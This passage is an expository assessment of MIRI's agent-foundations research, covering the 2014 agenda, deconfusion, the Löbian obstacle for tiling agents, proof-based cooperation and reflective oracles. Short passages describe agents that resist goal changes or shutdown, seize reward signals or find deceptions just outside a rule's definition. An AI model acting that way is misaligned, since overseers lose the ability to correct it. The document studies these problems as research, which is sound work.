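# MIRI's assessment of its agent-foundations research: what the results achieved and why they fell short

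## What MIRI was trying to do and how it judged a result

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. From about 2013 its main research programme was agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that reason and choose. MIRI's researchers hoped this theory would one day let somebody build a very capable AI system and have good grounds for trusting it. They proved several substantial theorems, but none gave a method for building a safe system. MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024.

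Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares shaped the programme more than anyone else. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Soares co-wrote the 2014 research agenda and became executive director at the start of June 2015, as Soares wrote on an online forum the following week.

MIRI has changed course several times. Its founders first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what he then called the Friendly AI problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about threats to human survival and about reasoning well. It then took up agent foundations. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a programme built around software, while agent foundations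 continued alongside it. Soares said in December 2020 that the software programme had "largely failed". After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research in 2023. It closed the Agent Foundations team in 2024, when its leaders no longer expected the team's results to arrive in time.

### Agents, models and alignment

In this field, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions that serve some goal. A person and a chess program are both agents. A formal model of an agent describes mathematically what it can observe, what it can do, and how it predicts and ranks the consequences of its actions.

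MIRI started from a model called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI is an agent that takes turns with its environment. It reads an input and writes an output, which affects what the environment does next. It tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward depends only on its inputs. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler programs more weight, and discards those that its observations contradict. No physical computer could run AIXI, but it serves as a precise definition of what it would mean to do well in an initially unknown environment.

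In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and his MIRI colleague Benya Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. A system could have either reliability or beneficial goals without the other. For example, a machine could reliably pursue the goal of turning everything within reach into diamond, which would be disastrous.

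### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early designs will contain mistakes. Most of the agenda concerns reliability, under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", because they saw the most questions there that a mathematician could start on right away.

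MIRI did not think that building a system and testing it would be enough. It cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects designs) to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this trick. MIRI argued that a system cleverer than its designers would find stranger shortcuts with worse consequences. Besides test results, the designers would therefore need a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Nobody can explain why a particular system should work before it exists, so the agenda took on only the statement of the problem and set four topics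 for that work.

Realistic world-models is the study of agents that learn about a world while they are part of it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that reads bits from an outside source and guesses the next one, weighing every computable source by its simplicity. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a counterpart to this theory for a real machine, which is inside the world it predicts and runs on that world's physics. The theory would need to specify which worlds could contain the machine, which of those worlds count as simple, and how to score the machine's performance. They also wanted goals that refer to the world itself, because an agent that maximises a reward signal does best by seizing control of the signal. But if such a goal concerns carbon atoms and the agent then discovers quantum mechanics, there must be a way to identify what counts as a carbon atom in its new picture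 of the world. They called this problem ontology identification.

In decision theory, an agent lists its available actions, works out what would happen under each, and takes the best. The second step is hard to define for a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, so for every other action it has to evaluate a situation that cannot arise. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, because neither player can physically affect the other, and recommends defection. But the copies run the same code and must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation and joint defection. To take this into account,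 a theory needs logical counterfactuals, which are statements of what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output from the one it has. Nobody had a satisfactory account of them. It was unclear, for example, whether a copy in another programming language should count as the same computation, or how to treat a program that matches the agent only 98 per cent of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. Soares and Fallenstein pictured a box containing a complex machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knew the machine would immediately know which chute the ball comes out of. Real reasoners don't have time to work out every consequence of what they know, and still have to make a sensible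 guess. The proposals that existed in 2014 had known faults. For example, Hutter and three co-authors had defined a way to assign initial probabilities to mathematical sentences that had attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had shown that no computation can approximate it.

The remaining topic under reliability, Vingean reflection, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict an intelligence greater than their own. An agent that designs a smarter successor cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. The agent has to trust the successor on general grounds, roughly that the successor reasons the way the agent does and that the agent's own reasoning is sound. But theorems of mathematical logic make it hard for an agent to draw this inference.

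These topics depend on one another. An agent inside the world it studies cannot compute everything its own model implies, so theories of embedded learning and of counterfactuals both need a theory of logical uncertainty.

Error tolerance was another challenge, alongside reliability. By default, an agent has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its goal. Soares and Fallenstein wanted "corrigible" agents, which reason as if they might themselves be flawed and therefore accept correction. Their test case was to specify preferences under which an agent shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, but doesn't want to cause or prevent the press. Only a partial solution existed. They doubted that penalties for deception would help, since a clever agent would look for deceptions that fall just outside the definition.

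Value specification, the last of the six topics, is the problem of how a machine could learn what people want. A machine trained on examples that label happy people "good" and suffering people "bad" might learn to build cheerful animatronic dolls. Soares and Fallenstein proposed research on systems that detect where the examples give no information and ask their operators.

MIRI chose problems for its agenda that allowed immediate progress, lay outside what other researchers were already doing, bore specifically on aligned systems, and were unsafe to leave to an AI. It left out program verification, which it thought crucial, because that field already had an active research community. The requirement that a problem bear specifically on alignment was the hardest to defend. MIRI granted that decision theory and logical uncertainty can sound like general AI theory, and that progress on them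 might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind. It replied that ordinary research might never supply the theory, because poorly understood methods could be good enough to produce a smarter-than-human system without being good enough to make it trustworthy.

### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

MIRI chose its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far easier, for instance with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. Soares explained in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that this is why many of its results describe machines that nobody could build.

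His example is the problem of programming a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, whose only task is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the computer may take apart anything to get the carbon.

For some tasks the answer is easy. One example is getting a high score from an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the replies. With unlimited computing power, one can treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, keep those that fit the observations so far, weight them by simplicity and give the replies that they predict will score highest. The box has to be indestructible because the method uses only the scores that the hypotheses predict, without examining how they arrive at them. If it were possible to break the box open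 and rewrite the score, the search would very likely select a plan that does so.

The diamond machine cannot work this way because it doesn't receive a score from a box. It must build a model of the world, predict how the world would change under each plan, and work out which predicted world contains the most diamond. To do that, it must be able to find the carbon atoms in its model, even after it revises the model to describe protons and electrons instead of atoms. In 2015 nobody could write such a program, even with unlimited computing power.

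Soares distinguished two kinds of problem in AI. For the first, we know a solution in principle but lack a practical one. At the time, he put computer vision and most of what deep learning was good at in this group. For the second, which MIRI worked on, we cannot write down even an impractical solution, and he took this as a sign that we do not yet understand the problem.

MIRI's favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while no move in chess follows necessarily from the one before. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by laying out the tree of all possible continuations and working backwards from the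 ends. No machine can search the whole tree, and Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion nearly half a century later, did not do so, but its designers thought in terms of trees and backward search. Someone with only Poe's concepts could not have begun to design such a program.

The precedent shows that a solution in principle can come first and prove useful, but readers commenting on the original post questioned whether assuming unlimited computing power brings the right difficulties to light. One suspected that the carbon-atom puzzle arises only for an agent with a single true model of the world. A machine with limited resources would keep several rough models and switch between them, and its builders would face a different, more practical question about how the models fit together. Another, Jacob Cannell, thought that useful AI would always be a mass of approximations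 too complex for formal analysis, which people would have to test by experiment. Soares replied with the example of the expert systems of the 1970s. Their builders could also have said that only complicated rules of thumb would ever work, but Judea Pearl and others then formalised probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of such rules. Soares expected that a programmer from the future could explain how an AI builds its model of the world. He also raised the possibility that the programmer would shrug and say it was a big neural network that had trained for a long time, which is a fair description of how people build today's leading systems.

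### Aiming at the Moon

MIRI explained the same idea to outsiders with a story about rockets, first published in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015). In the story, a civilisation learns to fly before it has calculus or any theory of how bodies move in space. Its engineers work on engines that do not explode, while a few theorists try to work out how fast and at what angle to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. The engineers find this absurd because nobody plans to fire rockets out of cannons or to go round in circles. But a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will miss, and people who cannot answer the cannonball question do not know enough to aim it.

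The story was meant to correct a misreading. People used to ask MIRI what would go wrong in an AI system whose designers had no theory of logical uncertainty, which is like asking whether a pilot would crash because he couldn't do arithmetic quickly enough. Soares answered that he had no such accident in mind. People need calculus to describe a rocket's curved path at all. Similarly, the existing theories of rational agents assumed that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, so they could not describe any machine that anyone might build. Soares wrote that the goal at this stage was not to solve particular engineering problems, but he did suggest that a large share of alignment research would be complete if researchers could program the diamond-making computer to do its job reliably.

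Yudkowsky turned the story into a dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), and set a stricter standard. Beth, who speaks for the theorists, says they are trying to raise the chance of success from about zero, not from 99 to 100 per cent. She says a real rocket might reach the Moon if someone can reason rigorously about why a simplified one would get there in good conditions, and definitely will not otherwise. When her critic Alfonso proposes to fit steering fins and correct the course along the way, she asks him to sketch the path of even an idealised rocket, and he cannot.

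The analogy explains MIRI's motive clearly, but as an argument it assumes a good deal. We already know that the motion of rockets has a compact theory and that this theory was what the engineers lacked, whereas nobody knew whether intelligence had one. The 2015 post conceded part of this, saying that researchers who do not yet have calculus cannot easily tell it from a dead end such as the study of the aether. A commenter on the post was harsher, comparing MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers who study the safety of Moon rockets on the basis of fire arrows. The reply in the thread was that MIRI more closely resembled Chinese mathematicians working on calculus and gravity, which is hard but far easier than safety engineering for a rocket that does not exist.

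### Deconfusion

By 2018 MIRI called its goal "deconfusion". It defined this as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", in a strategy update that several staff members wrote together and Nate Soares signed (Soares 2018).

Soares illustrated this with infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides of the equation. He wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out in the nineteenth century. On Cantor's account, two collections have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. If one adds eight new items to the front of an endless list, every old item moves down eight places, and the list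 still pairs off with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Subtraction fails because taking an endless collection away from an endless collection may leave nothing, eight things, or infinitely many. Soares stressed that he was a lesser mathematician than Cantor but still benefited, since people can learn a result once someone else has removed the confusion.

Soares thought AI research was still in the position of the ten-year-old. A program that plays Go reasons about a board, and there seems to be a sense in which a more dangerous system would reason about the real world, but he could not say what the difference is. A hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits apparently counts as a model of reality, even though a chessboard does not count as a small one. He suspected that even words like "optimization" and "aiming" were too vague to explain the difference.

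The update lists the conceptual progress to which, "according to me, at least", MIRI had contributed:

| Item on the 2018 list | What it is | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The understanding that AI accident risk is important | A change in what informed people take seriously | None |
| The understanding that aligned AI is possible in theory and worth basic research in advance | Includes the "Gandhi argument": a man who does not want to kill will refuse a pill that would make him want to, so agents tend to keep their goals | None |
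| Early statement of corrigibility | How to make an agent accept correction | None |
| Early statement of the Löbian obstacle | Why an agent that relies on formal proof struggles to trust a similar agent | Tiling agents |
| Early statement of subsystem alignment | How to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole | Embedded agency |
| Descriptions of other problems in the 2014 agenda | The topics set out above | Several |
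| Timeless decision theory and its successors, updateless and functional decision theory | Rules for choice when others can predict the choice | Functional decision theory |
| Logical induction | A way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims | Logical induction |
| Reflective oracles | A device that lets agents reason about agents like themselves | Reflective oracles |
| Robust cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma | Programs that read each other's code and cooperate on the strength of proofs, without becoming exploitable | None |
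| Universal inductors, model polymorphism and HOL-in-HOL | Smaller technical results on prediction and on logics that reason about themselves | None |
| More recent progress on Vingean reflection | Further work on trust in smarter successors | Tiling agents |

The entries are of different kinds. Logical induction is a body of theorems that anyone can check. The first two entries are claims to part of the credit for a shift in opinion, and that credit is much harder to assign. The early statements of subproblems are questions, not the answers one might have hoped for.

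Soares wrote in his update that "the point of these theories is just deconfusion." Solving the problems was not meant to tell anyone directly how to build a well-aligned system. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory, and he wrote that "they're not supposed to." A few years earlier, nobody could write down a theory of how, even in principle, to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. He was pleased that logical induction had made this possible, rather than with any single algorithm or theorem in the paper.

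Soares had already disclaimed particular engineering problems in 2015, before the logical induction paper existed, so this does not look like an excuse found after the fact. But in the same texts, MIRI also said its research should eventually help people who build AI. The 2014 agenda offers them conceptual tools for designing and evaluating safe approximations, and *MIRI's Approach* describes future programmers who deeply understand the solutions they develop. The 2018 update acknowledges that the findings will be useful only if they eventually affect how people build AI. Soares gave interval arithmetic as a modest example of what such a finding might look like. It replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This doesn't make anything faster, but an engineer who uses it knows how large the error can be.

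Deconfusion is also hard to verify from outside, since a researcher can feel less confused and still be mistaken. MIRI admits in the update that the evidence for deconfusion was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding let anyone do.

Each of MIRI's results can be judged by two independent tests. The first is whether it removed a confusion, so that people can now state and reason about something that used to lead them into nonsense. The second is whether it had engineering use, meaning that it tells the builder of a real AI system what to do, check or change. Shannon's account of chess passed both, though it took decades to become fully useful to engineers.

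## Tiling agents: can a reasoner trust its successor?

Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a successor too clever to predict, was already a technical subject when MIRI wrote its 2014 agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described the main difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted an agent that approves successors that reason and act by its own standards. They called this property tiling because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. Without it, whatever made the original system safe could be lost after a few rounds of self-improvement.

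### An agent that acts only on proofs

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, explained in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that researchers began with agents that use formal logic because logic already had good tools for self-reference. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a proof system, a fixed list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. It takes an action only if it can prove in this system that the action is safe.

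Suppose the agent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. The successor will be faster or better informed, so the agent cannot list the actions the successor will take. But the agent knows that the successor will act only after proving that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must also prove that any action the proof system proves safe is in fact safe.

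People take this step all the time. A mathematician who hears that a colleague has proved a theorem will usually believe it without reading the proof. But a sound proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic cannot, in general, take this step for its own proofs. This follows from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, which states that if a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P", then it can already prove P.

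The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Logicians can construct such a sentence in arithmetic, and it is an example of a fixed point. Now assume that the system proves "if P is provable, then P". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. Then the system proves "if L is provable, then P", because that is what L states.
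2. The system also proves that L is provable, since checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe.
3. From these two results the system proves P. So a proof of L would give a proof of P.
4. The system can go through this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
5. By assumption, it also proves "if P is provable, then P". Together these give "if L is provable, then P".
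6. But that sentence is L, so the system has now proved L. It follows that L is provable, and therefore P.

The argument works for any P. Let P be "releasing this poison gas is safe". If the agent's system could prove "if I can prove that releasing the gas is safe, then it is safe", it could also prove that releasing the gas is safe. A sound system cannot prove that false claim, so it cannot prove the conditional either. The agent therefore cannot rule out that its successor will find a proof that the gas is safe and release it. If the agent's system did prove the conditional for every action, it could prove every action safe, so its proofs would be worthless.

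However, a system can prove that a weaker one is sound, meaning that whatever the weaker one proves is true. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. Let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that T0 is sound, let T2 extend T1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T5 can approve a successor that uses T4, and that successor can approve one that uses T3. After five replacements, the agent uses T0 and cannot approve another agent of this kind. Starting with T1000 allows more replacements, but still a finite number. Combining all the numbered systems into one doesn't remove the limit, because the combined system cannot prove its own soundness. An agent that used it would have to give its successor one of the numbered systems, which would again allow only a finite number of replacements.

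MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. An agent meant to improve itself can approve only successors with weaker reasoning than its own, even if they are better in every other way.

Simply programming an agent to trust its successors is dangerous. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's successor will either press the button or make sure a later one does, so it leaves the button alone. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox. A good solution has to let the agent hand over to a successor without letting it put off the job forever.

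### Partial remedies

Benya Fallenstein's technique, parametric polymorphism, avoids the countdown by leaving its starting number unspecified. The agent's proof system contains a symbol, κ, that stands for some whole number, but no axiom specifies which one. The agent acts only if it can prove that the action keeps things safe for the next κ steps. It also has an axiom that lets it rely on a slightly weaker version of the system's own theorems: if κ is above zero, anything the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. A successor with the same system will prove that its actions are safe for κ steps. The original agent can then conclude that they are safe for κ − 1 steps, and if it also proves that its own first step is safe, that makes κ steps in total. The successor can therefore meet the agent's standard with the same proof system, so the system doesn't have to get weaker with each generation.

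The drawback is that the guarantee covers only a finite number of steps. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* similarly states that researchers knew "a decent amount" about tiling for agents that rely on proofs, as long as the chain of deferral was finite.

These results also depended on assumptions about the environment. Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that certain agents of this type can tile if they can prove that their environment has some basic, convenient properties. Soares then adapted the proof to causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), he showed that causal graphs with a specific structure are one such environment, and he simplified the conditions for building a "tiling meliorizer", an agent that switches from its default plan only if it can prove that another is at least as good. These results specify what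 the environment would have to be like, but they don't show that the real world meets those conditions.

Model polymorphism applies the same idea to models, the mathematical universes in which the agent's sentences can be interpreted. The agent leaves open which model its conclusions are about, instead of leaving a number open. This requires assuming that there is an endless series of extremely large infinite sets, which is far more than ordinary mathematics needs.

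Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar put some of this into working software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL is higher-order logic, the language of several proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs line by line. Fallenstein and Kumar described HOL inside HOL and, with an extra axiom about one of those very large sets, derived the principle that whatever HOL proves is true. They did not get around Löb's theorem, because the derivation uses an axiom that HOL lacks. In effect, they built the step from T0 to T1 in a real proof assistant, then showed how to extend it to model polymorphism. This is the closest the Löbian work came to engineering, but a proof assistant checks proofs that people give it and does not choose actions in the world.

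### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also have desirable consequences. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's source code. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

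Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if the other does, so joint defection looks as consistent as joint cooperation. But let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate in turn, so P would be true. This argument can be carried out within the proof system, so the system proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

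The agent that wants a successor would need "if P is provable, then P" for every P, including false ones, so it cannot have this principle. FairBot needs it only for a single P, which its own code makes true whenever P has a proof.

Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so renaming a variable was enough to stop them from cooperating. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they were written independently and in different languages. FairBot is also safe against a program that always defects, because a sound proof system contains no proof that such a program will cooperate. However, it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, when it could get a better score by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot defects against those programs and still cooperates with FairBot.

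A literal FairBot may never finish, because it has to search through infinitely many proofs before it can conclude that none exists. A real program would have to stop at some proof length, say k characters. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two bounded FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. This may be unexpected, since each program seems to need a proof about the other's search, which is as long as its own. The proof they find is short enough because it describes that search in general terms instead of replaying it step by step, so its length grows much more slowly than k. The result removes the need for unlimited computing power, but trying every proof up to length k would still take an impractical amount of computation.

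This work gave game theorists an exact account of how programs that can inspect each other might cooperate without being identical. But it applies only to players that are programs whose code others can read and prove things about, and it doesn't help an agent decide whether to trust a successor. Demski evidently wrote, in a reply under his 2024 post, that this type of reasoning still seemed potentially important for coordination, although he hoped to replace Löb's theorem with a related result called Payor's Lemma. To cooperate using this lemma, a program needs to prove only that joint cooperation will happen if it is provable, not that it will happen.

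### The solution Soares announced

In its 2018 update, MIRI took credit for an early statement of the Löbian obstacle. Nate Soares also wrote there that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" while working mainly on the new software programme. He gave this as an example of how separate lines of MIRI's research had turned out to be connected. In a footnote, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he was not putting much time into writing papers.

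It is not clear whether the paper ever appeared. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, March 2025) summarises earlier work on tiling. For agents that use logic, it mentions the 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and the serious obstacles that Löb's theorem created, but not a solution by Soares. This omission suggests that Soares's paper never appeared, but it is not conclusive, because the summary also leaves out the 2014 results of Fallenstein and Soares. Demski had written a few months earlier that there were many unpublished results and ideas about tiling, and Soares's solution may be one of them. Without a published proof, outsiders cannot check whether the solution works or what it assumes, so it should not count as a result.

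### From proofs to probabilities

Demski gave up on the Löbian approach. He wrote in the replies to his 2024 post that probabilistic tiling results seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thought that maximising expected value described an agent better than proving every action safe. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski and colleagues set out to do so, and presented their theorems as mathematical sketches.

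Their agents follow updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. This matters for tiling because an agent that wishes it could commit itself has a reason to rewrite its own code. For example, an agent might benefit if others believed it would punish a broken contract. Under standard decision theory, it won't punish anyone once the contract is broken, because punishing would leave it worse off and no longer achieve anything. So it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that does punish. An updateless agent punishes anyway, so it doesn't need the rewrite.

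A version of the theory called UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. Tiling is easy to prove for this version. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behavior without it. If an agent's rewards depend only on its behavior, and not on its hardware or programming language, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because everything happens in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust.

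UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, when that observation occurs. After observation o, it picks the action a that maximizes E(u | π(o) = a), the utility u that it expects, by its original probabilities, if its policy π answers o with a.

An agent that makes each choice separately may coordinate its choices poorly. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again, even though pressing green twice would have paid more. An agent that chooses this way has good reason to rewrite itself.

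Demski and colleagues first ruled such cases out by assumption, which gave them a theorem but did not explain why the agent should trust itself. Their main theorem comes closer to explaining it. An agent is considering modifying itself now so that it gives a certain response later. Since only behaviour counts, the modification is worth as much as pretending to modify itself and then giving that response anyway. This cannot be worth more than the best combination of an action now and a response later. The agent assumes that it would do at least that well if it left the later response to its own calculation of the best combination. It also assumes that its ordinary decision rule will give the same answer as this calculation when the time comes, and it knows that it will follow that rule. So leaving its code alone is at least as good as modifying it. The agent can conclude this without knowing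 which response it will choose, as Vingean reflection requires.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that each modification changes only one response, doesn't force further modifications, and is certain to work. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean requirement.

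I think this is the most informative thing about the new theorem, because it suggests which part of the original problem arose only from using proofs.

Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle once the agent uses probabilities, but it is still hard to explain how an agent can know that a decision will be good before knowing what the decision is. An agent with limited computing power would need a theory of logical uncertainty for this. Sam Eisenstat has a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a modified form of logical induction would allow "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)" theorems.

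Progress since then has been slow. In autumn 2024 Demski had no funding for the work and knew of nobody else still pursuing it. He later obtained funding for 2025 and 2026. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) reports a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, so self-modification is no longer a separate class of actions with guaranteed effects. He called it an incremental improvement. In February 2026 he was still trying to choose an achievable next theorem (*Coherent Care*, 2026). He wanted to cover cases in which an agent's basic concepts change, because he thought this was important for trust between humans and AI systems.

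### What a builder could do with it

The Löbian work succeeded as deconfusion. It shows exactly why an agent that relies on proofs has difficulty approving a copy of itself, a problem that was easy to overlook before 2013, and why simply telling the agent to trust its successors does not solve it.

Tiling-agents research has not been used to engineer AI systems that act in the world. Gradient descent produces networks that do not search for a proof before they act and have no list of axioms that a designer could weaken or strengthen. A builder therefore cannot apply parametric polymorphism to such a network or check whether the Löbian obstacle affects it. The probabilistic theorems are closer to how such systems might reason, but they assume an agent with an explicit utility function and a known decision rule, which trained networks lack.

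A reader of Demski's 2024 post asked whether the obstacle mattered much. The reader suggested that designers could keep the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become more powerful, as current deep learning does, so the system would not have to approve a rewrite of its own foundations. The reply, again evidently Demski's, was that if nobody understands the algorithm, nobody can rule out inner agents that form their own views about self-improvement. That is a reason to worry about trained systems, but a tiling theorem doesn't provide a way to find such agents or deal with them.

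Demski still considers tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, because the same mathematics might describe when people can justifiably trust an AI, or when an AI would let people correct it. MIRI later grouped these questions under the name robust delegation. But Demski also wrote that researchers could fully solve tiling for agents with logical uncertainty and still learn little about when humans should trust AI. Such a solution would mainly show how an AI with precisely specified values can preserve them, and nobody yet knows how to specify the values.

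## Reflective oracles: agents that can model one another

An agent that designs a smarter successor has to reason about a system stronger than itself, while one that bargains or competes may face an equal that is also reasoning about it. Before 2015, the standard models of ideal reasoning could not describe two such equals. MIRI addressed this with the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that lets programs predict other programs that use the same device.

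### The grain of truth problem

AIXI, the model MIRI started from, uses computer programs as its hypotheses. A program whose shortest description is K bits long gets a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its actions, provided the true environment is one of these programs.

The list contains only programs that a computer could run, so it does not include another AIXI. One reason no computer could run AIXI is that some programs on the list stop producing output, and no general method can tell whether they will ever start again. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor pointed out in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015) that AIXI therefore cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI. Real agents are never more powerful than the world that contains them. Fallenstein described AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor in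 conference slides as the closest thing to a definition of optimal learning, but called this problem "a pretty fundamental flaw" in them.

Game theorists had met the same difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about each other's strategies. They proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. But their proof assumes that each player starts by giving the others' actual strategies some probability above zero, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the players' best responses when they are uncertain which strategies from the set they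 face.

Small solutions are easy to find. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. Each player's best plan is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and to defect from then on. The other player already considers this plan possible.

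MIRI's blog announcement *New paper* (2016) gives an example of how easily best responses can fall outside the set of strategies that players consider. The example adds tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, to the set. A player who thinks that its opponent probably always defects, but might be playing tit for tat, may do best to defect until the opponent cooperates and then play tit for tat. That plan is not in the set. Adding it gives the players another strategy to consider, which creates new best responses outside the set. Including every possible strategy does not work either, because an infinite game has too many of them to give each a positive probability.

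### An oracle that programs can ask about themselves

Unlimited computing power does not remove the difficulty, as the game of Matching Pennies shows. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If the first will choose heads, the second can predict this and choose tails. But then the first can predict that and choose tails too. No pair of choices is stable, and if each program runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

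In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop. But it doesn't help the two players, because it cannot in general predict programs that can themselves use one. If it could, a program could ask the oracle what it was about to do and then do the opposite.

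Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided this paradox with an oracle that answers some questions at random. Each question names a program M, which may toss coins and consult the oracle, and a number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that are certain to finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions:

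- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

The probabilities in these conditions are M's output probabilities when it runs with this same oracle. This makes the definition circular, so it is not obvious that any oracle satisfies it.

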